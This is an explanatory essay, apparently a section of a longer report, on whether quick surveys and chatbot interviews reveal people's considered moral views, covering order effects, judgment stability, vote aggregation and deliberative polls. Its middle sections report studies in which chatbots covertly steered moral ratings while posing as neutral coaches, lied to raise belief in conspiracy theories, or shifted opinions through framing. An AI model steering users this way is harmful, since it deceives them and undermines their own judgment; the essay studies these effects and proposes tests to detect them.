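In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked participants to choose between two options in a moral dilemma. Participants then examined reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other option, or both, and chose again. Most made the same choice. In experiments of this design, the first choice predicts the final choice far better than the reasons do, and people rate reasons for their own choice more highly.

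Bias surely explains some of that last finding, but a person who chose an option for a particular reason will also naturally think well of that reason when she sees it in print. The design cannot distinguish someone who dismissed the opposing reasons from someone who weighed them and found them weaker. The experiment therefore provides evidence about whether people's choices changed, but little evidence about whether those choices became more coherent.

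A single counterexample seems to change people's moral views more than a list of reasons does. In two experiments, psychologists took people who strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle, roughly that one should do whatever produces the most good, and gave them a dilemma in which almost everybody thinks it would be wrong to act on that principle. The standard example is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs. Participants judged the act wrong, noticed that this conflicted with their principle, and became less confident in it. They remained less confident for a time after seeing the dilemma.

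The participants had a judgment and a principle that conflicted, and they revised one of them, which is almost exactly the fourth step of Rawls's method and bears directly on coherence. This also suggests why Stanley's participants were so hard to move. They were reading other people's reasons, which they could rate as poor, while the counterexample showed people that their principle conflicted with a verdict they had just reached themselves. Ana narrowed her principle for the same reason when she thought of the vaccine question.

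A counterexample produces a narrow equilibrium, and which one may depend on the organiser who chooses it. The surgeon case weakens people's faith in maximising good results. The submarine captain case might weaken their faith in a ban on killing the innocent, if they met it first. A procedure that offered only one of these cases would steer its participants towards a conclusion, even though the logic was sound at each step.

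Both results are hard to reconcile with America in One Room, where opinions on some policies changed a lot in a weekend. The most likely explanation is the difference in subject matter. A moral dilemma includes every relevant fact from the start, so that it isolates a moral principle. In the surgeon case, for example, more thought can't reveal that the patients would have recovered anyway. Opinions about refugees or the minimum wage depend on facts that many voters have never heard, and a briefing can supply them. The dilemma experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much opinion on policy would change, though they may be a fair guide to how much the purely moral part of it would.

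### Philosophers in a hurry and at leisure

Years of practice might change moral judgments even if a few minutes of reflection do little. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In Switch, a person diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it kills one. The other version was either Push, in which he stops the boxcar by pushing a hiker into its path, or Drop, in which he drops someone into its path through a trapdoor.

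The order in which people saw the cases affected their judgments, though it should not have. People who saw Switch first rated it 3.2 on average, on the good side of neutral, while those who had just judged Push or Drop rated it 4.2, on the bad side. The difference was 0.62 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect that started the argument about the Cognitive Reflection Test, and it came from a far larger sample.

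The researchers asked half the participants to reflect by considering arguments for and against their first reaction and thinking about other versions of the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case against 49. The order of the cases affected them just as much, and it affected philosophers as much as anyone else. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. The gap was smaller for other philosophers (42% and 52%). That difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that specialists are less affected by order. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were no less affected either. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest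 post on a philosophy site, says that researchers have since confirmed the findings on order.

In another set of cases, wording also affected whether people chose a safe programme or a gamble that would save either everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options described how many would die, and 32% when equivalent options described how many would be saved. A charitable reading is that people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes the safe programme sound better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should then have the same effect in the next case, but people who had already seen the opposite wording moved back towards an even split.

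Participants instructed to reflect were less likely to give the two trolley cases the same rating (39% against 54%), and they judged pushing or dropping a person more harshly. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a newer experiment with a similar result. People who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, and no more or less sensitive to consequences. Paxton, Ungar and Greene had expected reflection to make people more utilitarian, so even the direction of the change is in dispute.

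Here, reflection changed answers without making them more stable. A participant who had reflected carefully on Switch would quite often have reached a different answer if she had seen the cases in the other order. An organiser who saw that reflection had changed the ratings could therefore easily mistake the new ratings for considered ones.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about moral principles. In their earlier 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect after judging cases in one order, and 46% after the other. The doctrine holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The new study did not reproduce that result (59% and 62%), but 32% of philosophers who had judged Drop thought it better to harm a person face to face than less personally, compared with 22% of those who had judged Push. Non-philosophers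 showed no detectable difference.

One explanation is that philosophers are better at bringing their principles into line with their judgments, even when an experimenter has influenced those judgments. The evidence is mixed, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman say. If the explanation holds, it is a problem for any procedure that seeks coherence in one sitting. The participant would leave with a principle and judgments that fit together, but would have left with different ones if the software had presented the cases in another order. Rawls presumably did not want the equilibrium to depend on the order of the cases, though he did not promise that it would be unique.

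### The same question on another day

People expect moral opinions to last. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* points out that a diner can order pasta one day and pizza the next without being criticised, but that someone who condemns capital punishment one day and accepts it the next should have a reason.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether the opinions last. They asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how long a transplant would extend their lives, how many relatives depended on them and how long they had been waiting. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs recurred across sessions, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. Thirty people took part in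 the first study and 82 in the second.

Three of the six pairs were easy, with over 90% of participants favouring the same patient. In the second study, participants made their usual choice in these pairs at least 99% of the time on average, compared with between 86% and 88% in the three hard pairs. The lowest possible figure is 50%, because a person's usual choice is the one they made more often. Someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time would give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions nearly a quarter of the time. Individuals also varied widely, with some almost always making the same choice and others much closer to 50%.

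These changes were not accidental clicks, since the software asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time. The researchers also offered no new arguments that could have changed their minds. Participants changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult and, to a lesser extent, on pairs that took them longer. Even for hard pairs, the median answer took only six or seven seconds. Slower decisions might have been more stable, although the trolley results give little reason to expect it. Boerstler and colleagues also mention a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which between 8% and 20% of participants changed their judgment about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

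Inconsistent individual answers may not matter to a pollster. Suppose 70% of a population usually favours one patient, and everyone departs from their usual answer one time in seven. On any given day, about 64% will favour that patient, and a sample of a thousand would still detect the majority. This is the strongest argument for the quick survey, and it works whenever the only thing that matters is which side has more support.

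Wavering matters more where a rule depends on a threshold, such as the 0.723 cut-off for Anthropic's public constitution. A statement that 86% of each opinion group steadily supports would score 0.74 and be included. If everyone voted against their usual opinion one time in twenty, support in each group would fall to about 82% and the score to 0.68, so the statement would be excluded. Nobody knows how steady those participants were, and people may waver less about "AI should be respectful" than about who should get a kidney. But some of the statements near the cut-off would probably have fallen on the other side of it if the vote had been held on a different day. The problem is worse in the moral graph, where only a handful of people voted on each arrow.

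Boerstler and colleagues did not test whether answers would be more stable after reflection, but such a test would not be hard to run. Half the participants could hear the best case for each patient before the first session, and the researchers could count how often each half changed its answers over the following two weeks. If reflection left most majority judgments unchanged but made individuals' answers much more stable, that would be a serious problem for defenders of the quick survey, because a constitution or an overlapping consensus is meant to rest on what people will go on affirming.

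### Thinking alone before the discussion starts

A deliberative poll cannot separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of the discussion. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer followed a citizens' jury on an environmental issue in Australia and found that jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. They call what jurors did in that first phase "deliberation within".

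If this holds generally, a consultation could keep much of the benefit of deliberation without the expense of bringing people together for a weekend. Participants could read, listen to experts and think on their own. That result would also fit the contrast between dilemmas and policies, since an information phase gives people relevant facts that a trolley problem leaves no room for.

One jury on one issue is limited evidence, and the design favours whichever phase comes first. Jurors who arrive knowing little have the most to learn at the start, so their opinions have already changed by the time the discussion begins. The jurors also knew that they would discuss the issue later. If people think harder when they expect to justify themselves, as Kunda concluded, part of the change during private reflection was due to the expected discussion. Kneer and colleagues found no such effect when they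 asked participants for reasons, but people who type a reason into a box do not expect anyone to argue with it. Cancelling the discussion might therefore weaken the private reflection too. Comparing a jury that expects to discuss the issue with one that expects only to fill in a form would test this.

Discussion may also improve how people reason, apart from any change in the direction of their opinions. Niemeyer, in *How Deliberation Happens*, quotes the view that humans reason poorly alone but not in groups, and offers a method for measuring how far citizens reason together. This method comes closer to measuring coherence than anything in a deliberative poll's questionnaire. But a group can reason well together even if one of its members still holds two conflicting beliefs afterward.

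### What fifteen minutes can do

The argument for quick surveys is correct for easy questions. Fifteen minutes, about as long as the moral graph trial or a Habermas Machine question takes, is more than enough for them. People gave the same answer to the uncontroversial kidney cases nearly every time, so an organiser would learn almost nothing by giving them a night to think.

On harder questions, fifteen minutes is long enough to show someone a fact she didn't know or a case where her principle works badly. Either can change her answer, and the case can also make her views more coherent. Asking her to take her time or explain her answer probably won't do much. Showing people a list of opposing reasons will leave most of their answers unchanged, and the organiser should not report that those answers survived a serious challenge, because few people may have taken the list seriously.

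No single sitting can show that an answer is stable from one day to the next, however well the organisers fill it. Longer procedures have no automatic advantage here, as the later reversion of opinions from Dallas shows. What would help is cheap:

| Addition to a short procedure | What the organiser would learn |
|---|---|
| Show the cases or stories in a random order | How far the answers depend on the order |
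| Ask how difficult each question was | Which answers are most likely to waver |
| Present awkward cases for both sides, not just one | Whether people keep their principle or give it up |
| Ask the same question again a week later | Which answers last |

The last of these takes each participant perhaps two minutes. In the moral graph trial, it would have shown whether people who judged that a character had become wiser still thought so after forgetting how well GPT-4 told the story.

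## Whether a chatbot helps people reflect or steers them

A person can hold an opinion for years because somebody once talked her into it. Asking her the same question a week later shows whether her answer lasts, but not whether it came from her own thinking or from the interviewer.

A person can be influenced without being steered. Ana changed her mind about chatbots and abortion after a friend objected, but she was still reflecting, because she tested the objection against her other beliefs and rejected part of it. Suppose a chatbot had interviewed her instead. It might have asked how alone the girl would feel if nobody answered her, or what would happen if one system gave the same verdict to millions of people. Both questions are fair and would make Ana think, but the first might lead her to favor giving a verdict and the second to favor withholding it. If her conclusion depends on which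 question the chatbot happens to choose, the chatbot has steered her, even if it never stated an opinion.

### A coach with a hidden direction

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how far a chatbot can push moral judgments. They recruited 53 people with an average age of 23 at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, and rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9. After each scene, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. The chatbot discussed the act and tried to change their rating for four scenes, and chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs, for the other four. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts once more.

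The instructions for the persuading chatbot described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position". If a participant's rating was above 5, the chatbot had to bring up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer, and if the rating was below 5, aggravating ones, such as irreversible harm. It was supposed to use questions and comparisons, without revealing which way it was pushing. Its main stated goal was to make the rating "more justified and more reflective". Without the hidden direction, the instructions would suit a chatbot meant to help people reflect.

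Twenty-six participants experienced a push in both directions and returned for the last rating. Their average ratings were:

| | Before the conversation | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Harmless conversation | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The shift towards strictness is large for five minutes of conversation. The shift towards leniency is much smaller, although it was somewhat larger among all 47 people who returned. Their average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

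Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Somebody who rates an act unusually harshly will often rate it less harshly the next time, even if nobody has argued with her. The steady average after harmless conversations doesn't rule this out, since high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up would cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore split those ratings by whether they started above or below 5, and compared each group with the matching persuasion condition. Just after the conversation, only the ratings the chatbot had tried to change had moved. Regression therefore doesn't explain the immediate effect, although the result for leniency only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

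The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings from the harmless conversations fell significantly on their own, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues count this as persistence, but it also narrowed the gap between the two sets of changes. They don't report how the matched ratings changed from the first measurement to the last, which would show how much of the effect survived. They also describe the effect as growing stronger, although the ratings just after the conversation and two weeks later did not differ significantly.

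A deeper problem is that the design doesn't clearly separate steering from helping people reflect. Someone who rates the manager's favoritism at 8 has presumably thought about the harm it does, so a fair-minded friend might well ask about circumstances that could excuse it. The Hong Kong chatbot raised the same considerations. It chose its direction at random only when a rating was exactly 5, so the experiment can't show whether it could have moved people who began with the same harsh judgment in either direction. The harmless conversations don't help because they included no moral discussion. A better control would be a chatbot that discussed the manager without pushing for a harsher or milder judgment.

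Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the persuasion. That may be true, but nobody asked them whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds. The ratings don't settle this, because people can find a chatbot convincing even on a topic like cats.

Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. These ratings barely moved when the chatbot pushed towards leniency, and when it pushed towards strictness they rose significantly only at the two-week follow-up. People who sincerely come to think an act less wrong usually want less punishment for it, so a change in immorality ratings alone looks more like compliance than a change in moral outlook. However, the average punishment ratings did move in the expected directions by smaller amounts, and 26 people are too few to show that judgments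 of immorality changed without judgments of punishment.

### Better than champion debaters

The Hong Kong conversations lasted five minutes and used a model that was not among the most capable of 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six stronger models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of these, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without knowing which, and rated it again.

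Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points, members of the public by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Eight more hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place did not significantly improve their results.

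The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to a human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted changes of opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many false claims they had heard.

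This gives less reason to expect that people will notice when a chatbot steers them. The concern is somewhat smaller for interviews that consist of short questions, because they contain few claims. In the moral graph trial, the greater risk therefore comes from the values cards and stories, since GPT-4 wrote most of their text.

Most of the effect eventually wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, and the AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A temporary effect could still distort a consultation, because a chatbot's constitution or a moral graph would incorporate the answer a person gives on the day and keep it after she had gone back to her old opinion.

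### When evidence does the work

Some changes of mind under a chatbot's influence do look like responses to good reasons. In a 2024 study, conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and a chatbot then argued against it. The researchers changed one feature at a time:

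| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| They warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| They told the AI to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence eliminated most of the effect, but disclosing the AI's purpose reduced it little or not at all. A second experiment showed that regression to the mean could explain little of the drop in belief, since belief fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about an unrelated topic. The experiments could detect only large differences between versions, of about six or seven points, so they may have missed a modest effect of disclosing the purpose. Participants who changed their minds mostly said that facts and logic had persuaded them, and the results support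 their account.

The same kind of chatbot can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people who were unsure about a theory to a chatbot that argued for it or against it, and allowed the chatbot to lie. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and the chatbot that made them as more collaborative.

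So people respond to what looks like evidence. That is better than responding to flattery, but it makes their conclusions depend on the honesty of whoever supplies the evidence. When Costello and colleagues instructed the chatbot to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief much less, by 4.6 points, while the amount it reduced belief stayed at 11.0 points.

An honesty rule would protect moral judgments much less. Most of the conspiracy theories were false, so a chatbot that had to tell the truth had little to say for them. In a moral dispute, both sides usually have true and relevant points. A chatbot could steer Ana by mentioning only the frightened girl, or only the millions of other users, without saying anything false. The Hong Kong instructions relied on this kind of selection, and they also told the chatbot to admit when it was uncertain about a fact.

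### Chatbots that nobody told to persuade

A model can influence people without being told to. Experiments on models instructed to persuade may therefore still be relevant to a model that interviews people in a values study, even though the interviewer has no such instruction.

Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbot summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions, although the summaries answered simple questions and were not meant to change anyone's mind. The facts in them were accurate, according to Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026). The researchers attribute the effect to biases in the models, which presumably affect what a summary includes and emphasises.

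A chatbot can steer people through framing alone. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change American defence spending after using a neutral chatbot or one of two that framed the issue in terms of particular values. The researchers controlled the content, and people who used the value-framed chatbots made significantly different budget choices from those who used the neutral one. The study covers only one policy, but a chatbot that interviews people about their values can hardly avoid framing, because it has to put their answers into words.

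People are probably easiest to influence on subjects they have never thought about. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* reports on a University of Washington study that asked 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* explains that the researchers secretly added an instruction to each message, for instance telling the model to respond as a radical left Democrat. Talking to these models shifted participants' opinions. How a chatbot should behave is also a new subject for most people, as the many "don't know" answers about AI glasses suggest, so an interviewer's slant may be especially likely to sway their answers in a consultation about AI.

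Designers can try to build a chatbot that only prompts reflection. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes one for personal decisions. The chatbot keeps a profile of how a user has been thinking, and chooses between a question that broadens her view and one that takes an existing thought further. The experiment compares it with a chatbot that has the same goals but no profile. This can show whether the profile helps, but not whether either chatbot leads people towards particular decisions. Users reflect unaided before the chatbot joins in, and values studies could copy this feature. A researcher could then compare the two stages to see which considerations first came from the chatbot.

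Revel's chatbot prepared people for a group discussion and had a sensible instruction not to direct them. The Yale result shows why the instruction is not evidence that the chatbot followed it.

### Tests that could tell them apart

No single experiment can separate reflection from steering, but several tests would each catch some cases of steering. All of them can also mislead:

| Test | Result that suggests steering | How it can mislead |
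|---|---|---|
| Reverse the direction of the argument | People end up wherever the chatbot pushes them | Someone who hears only one side has a reason to move towards it |
| Change the model | Another model's interviews produce different values | Models with similar training may share a slant |
| Disclose the prompt and ask again | People withdraw their answers | People who resent the trick may overreact |
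| Retest after some weeks | The new answer fades | People forget good reasons too |
| Check the fit with other judgments | The new answer conflicts with the person's other views | A successful deception can change those views as well |

The conspiracy experiments illustrate the last problem. Chatbots that argued for one conspiracy theory also raised belief in others that the conversation had not covered. A researcher who checked only whether the participants' new beliefs fit together would have found them consistent.

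The experiments also included a version of disclosure. After the chatbot had argued for a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. Participants had not accepted the theory for reasons they would stand by. But the second conversation also included arguments against the theory, so the fall doesn't show what disclosure alone would have done.

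Reversal is the most informative of the five if each person eventually hears both sides. Half of the participants would talk first to a chatbot that raises considerations for a particular verdict on abortion, then to one that raises considerations against it. The other half would talk to the chatbots in the opposite order. If both halves finished with much the same spread of opinions, the considerations would have mattered more than their order. If each half stuck with the side it heard first, or moved to the side it heard last, their final opinions would reflect the order. Philosophers' answers to the trolley problem give some reason to expect such an order effect.

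### What values studies have tested

Persuasion researchers have now run most of these tests in some form, but researchers who use chatbots to find out people's values have run very few. In the moral graph trial, Klingefjord and colleagues do not appear to have reversed a story, repeated the interviews with a second model, shown participants the prompts or questioned them again weeks later. Participants agreed that their values expressed what they cared about, but this measures satisfaction rather than whether those values fit their other judgments. People whom the Hong Kong chatbot had steered might well have said the same about their new ratings.

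Klingefjord and colleagues argue that their format resists manipulation. They think a person learns what to attend to only by living by a value, so they expect it to be harder to make people claim a value they have never used, through a rousing speech or social pressure. This is plausible when a politician wants to spread a slogan, but less reassuring about the chatbot interviewer, which drafts the card and can make an unfamiliar line sound like something the participant meant.

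Researchers could easily test this argument by having GPT-4 add one line with no basis in the interview to each card, then counting how many participants removed it. If most did, much of the trust that Klingefjord and colleagues place in the cards would be justified. The researchers would need to tell participants about the added line afterwards and delete it from the cards.

The developers of the Habermas Machine came closer to testing this, although their system drafts group statements and doesn't interview anyone. They checked whether slanted statements moved opinions, and they compared the system with human mediators, which is similar to changing the model. Groups also converged when a human's statement won, which suggests the convergence didn't depend on one model's way of writing. This doesn't show that groups would have converged on the same positions either way.

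A values study could test whether the choice of model affects its results at little extra cost. If 500 people all answered the same question, half could talk to one company's model and half to another's. If about a fifth of the participants in one half expressed a value, researchers could reliably detect a difference only if that value were roughly ten percentage points more or less common in the other half. The comparison would miss a subtle slant but would detect a model that regularly turned religious convictions into cards about personal growth.

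## Whether individual equilibria add up to a collective one

Suppose a values study passed all these tests. Its chatbot steers nobody, its participants have weeks to think and hear the best objections to their views, and each of them reaches a wide reflective equilibrium. The organisers still have to turn several hundred coherent views into one. If they use majority vote, the result can contradict itself even though each participant's views are consistent.

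### Three coherent people and an incoherent group

Priya, Tom and Marta have to decide whether a chatbot should answer a user who asks which common medicines are dangerous to take together. They vote on three claims:

| | This request risks serious harm | If so, the chatbot should refuse | The chatbot should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Marta | No | Yes | No |
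| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Priya thinks someone could use the answer to hurt themselves, and that this settles the matter. Tom sees the same danger but rejects the rule because he thinks far more people ask to stay safe. Marta accepts the rule but thinks the risk is small because every packet carries the same warnings.

Each person's views are consistent, yet the majority holds that the request risks serious harm, that the chatbot should refuse if it does, and that the chatbot should not refuse. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had earlier noticed the same pattern in courts where several judges decide a case together.

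Further reflection need not remove the contradiction, since none of the three has made a mistake. Adding voters need not remove it either. If 40% of a population agree with Priya, 35% with Tom and 25% with Marta, then 75% see a serious risk, 65% accept the rule and only 40% want a refusal. With these three views, the contradiction appears whenever no view is held by more than half the population.

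### List and Pettit's theorem

A better voting rule might seem to be the remedy. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can meet all of the following conditions when people judge logically connected claims like these:

1. Universal domain. The rule works for any combination of individual views, as long as each person's own view is complete and consistent.
2. Anonymity. Two people could swap their views without changing the result.
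3. Systematicity. The group's verdict on a claim depends only on what individuals think of that claim, and it depends on this in the same way for every claim.
4. Collective rationality. The group reaches a verdict on every claim, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

The three voters are enough to show why. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of people on each side can matter, and a given number must have the same effect on every claim. All three claims split the voters two to one, so the group must side with the majority on all of them or with the minority on all of them. Siding with the majority produced the contradiction. Siding with the minority means denying the risk with Marta, rejecting the rule with Tom and refusing with Priya. But in standard logic, rejecting "if the request is risky, refuse" means holding that the request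 is risky and that the chatbot should not refuse, which contradicts the group's other two conclusions.

### Which condition to give up

The usual solution is to vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion. The group accepts the risk and the rule, so the chatbot refuses. This gives up systematicity, because the verdict on refusing no longer depends on what anyone thinks about refusing. Two of the three people also get an outcome they reject. And Marta has a reason to misreport her view, because she believes the rule but can prevent the refusal she opposes by voting against the rule.

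The group could instead vote only on the conclusion. The chatbot would then answer the user, but the group would have no shared reason for this, since Tom and Marta disagree about both premises.

Anthropic's public constitution came from votes on general principles, while OpenAI asked people to rank particular answers. If a developer asked the same group to do both, the group could approve a set of principles and then reject the answers that follow from them, even if each person's views were coherent. The developer might conclude that people had misunderstood the principles, when the mismatch came from combining their votes.

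Another option is to let the group have no view on some claims. Suppose it accepts a claim only if more than two thirds of its members do. Fewer than a third then reject any accepted claim, so for any three accepted claims, at least one person accepts all of them. If that person is consistent, the three claims are too. The public constitution happened to meet this threshold, because a statement could score 0.723 only if at least 72.3% of each opinion group agreed with it. But the rule guarantees consistency only among two or three claims at a time. Four claims that cannot all be true can each have 75% support from consistent people. The rule would also leave Priya, Tom and Marta with nothing to tell the user as a group, since no claim has the support of more than two thirds of them.

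List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, relaxes universal domain instead. Suppose people can stand in a line so that, on every claim, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of people, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are coherent. Priya, Tom and Marta can't form such a line, because each is alone on one claim and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. If Marta wanted a refusal for some other reason, such as a belief that only pharmacists should give this advice, the three could line up with Priya in the middle, and the majority would share her view on all three claims.

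No organiser can order people to hold views that line up. But discussion might bring them closer to it.

### Agreeing about what the disagreement is

Rankings pose a similar problem. Suppose people are choosing between three policies for a chatbot that gets a question about abortion: silence, setting out both sides, or giving a verdict. A third of them prefer silence, then both sides, then a verdict. Another third prefer both sides, then a verdict, then silence. The rest prefer a verdict, then silence, then both sides. Majorities prefer silence to both sides, both sides to a verdict, and a verdict to silence. Each policy loses to another, so whoever decides which two to vote on first can decide the winner. This is a majority cycle, like the one in the moral graph.

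The last group causes the cycle because, if the policies run from least to most outspoken, its members like both ends better than the middle. A ranking is "single-peaked" along an order when the person has one favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it on either side. If everyone's ranking is single-peaked along the same order, cycles cannot arise, and with an odd number of voters the favourite of the voter in the middle beats every alternative. People can disagree about the best option as long as they see the options as points on the same scale.

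List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation has this effect. They compared how participants in nine deliberative polls ranked policies before and after the event. For each of 13 issues, they took every possible order of the options, calculated the share of people whose rankings were single-peaked along it, and recorded the highest share. With three options, that share is always at least two thirds. A ranking fails only if it puts the middle option last, and at least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of people, so an order with that option in the middle fits everyone else. With four options the minimum is a third, and with five it is about 13%.

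| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Electricity policies in six Texas polls, and sharing tax revenue between towns around New Haven | 49% | 63% |
| Some | Goals for electricity supply in three of the Texas polls | 31% | 42% |
| A lot | Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport | 75% | 74% |

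The share rose most on sharing tax revenue, from 52% to 80%. Half of the New Haven participants discussed taxes first and half discussed the airport first. In both groups, most or all of the rise came during the discussion of taxes, which is good evidence that the event itself caused it.

People who had learned more also changed more. Where List and colleagues could measure knowledge, the share rose by an average of 15 percentage points among participants who finished well informed and 5 points among the rest. On the three prominent issues, the share rose among the well informed and fell among the others. So participants do not seem to have merely copied a familiar party's ranking, which would have taken little learning.

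The chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same favourite policy fell on nine of the 13 issues, so growing agreement on the best policy does not explain the rise. List and colleagues write that when people come to disagree more, "they come to agree about what they are disagreeing about".

That is the best evidence in this literature that deliberation can help individual views fit together, but it has weaknesses. All 13 issues had an option that beat or tied with every other both before and after the weekend, so deliberation made cycles less likely but didn't remove an actual one. The polls also collected rankings rather than judgments about connected claims, so they don't show that deliberation would solve the problem Priya, Tom and Marta face.

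The third weakness is that the best-fitting order need not mean anything to the participants. For tax revenue, the order was an easily recognised scale, from full local control, through voluntary agreements and incentives, to compulsory sharing. In one of the Texas polls, it ran from fossil fuels to wind and solar, then conservation, then buying electricity from elsewhere, and it is hard to say what that order measures. Most participants liked the two green options in the middle best, and such a common preference can raise the share even if participants don't understand the choice in the same way.

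On abortion, people may be unable to agree even on a common scale. One person sees a question about killing, another sees one about a woman's control of her body, and Ana sees one about the influence of a machine that talks to millions. Getting all three to rank the options on the same one of these scales would require persuading two of them that they had misunderstood the issue.

### Whether reasons and policies line up

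The Deliberative Reason Index, which Niemeyer and his co-authors developed, measures something closer to coherence. It measures how far people who agree about the reasons also agree about the policies, and how far people who disagree about one disagree about the other. It involves four steps:

1. Each participant sorts some 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree". These include facts, values and attitudes.
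2. She ranks a few policies, usually fewer than ten.
3. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate two correlations, one between their answers on the statements and one between their rankings of the policies.
4. They measure how far apart the two correlations are, and combine the results for all pairs into a score for the group.

Suppose two people's answers on the statements correlate at 0.8 but their policy rankings correlate at only 0.2. This pair lowers the group's score because they share most of their reasons but want different policies. Another pair, with correlations of −0.3 on both, raises the score. They disagree about both reasons and policies, but their disagreement about policies is as large as their disagreement about reasons would suggest.

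One of the forums was a citizens' jury on a rough track through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland. Jurors considered statements such as "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas such as the Daintree", and ranked five options, from surfacing the track to closing it. At the start, they agreed much more about the statements than about what to do, and the group scored −0.07, roughly what random answers would produce. Niemeyer and his co-authors blame this on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. By the end, the score was 0.49.

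Scores on the index rose in 16 of the 19 forums studied. Taking part raised them by about 0.11 on average, on a scale that in practice runs from 0 to 1. In a Swedish study, two groups that deliberated improved, while a control group that only answered the survey twice did not. The groups that improved most had first spent time building trust and writing their own rules for the discussion. When groups skipped this step and the issue was complex, expecting to influence policy seemed to make their reasoning worse. This complicates using a citizens' forum to write binding rules for AI.

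The evidence comes only from forums in Western countries, and the analysis covers 387 of the 722 people who took part. Some of the improvement may come from information rather than discussion, as Goodin and Niemeyer's study of the same rainforest jury suggests.

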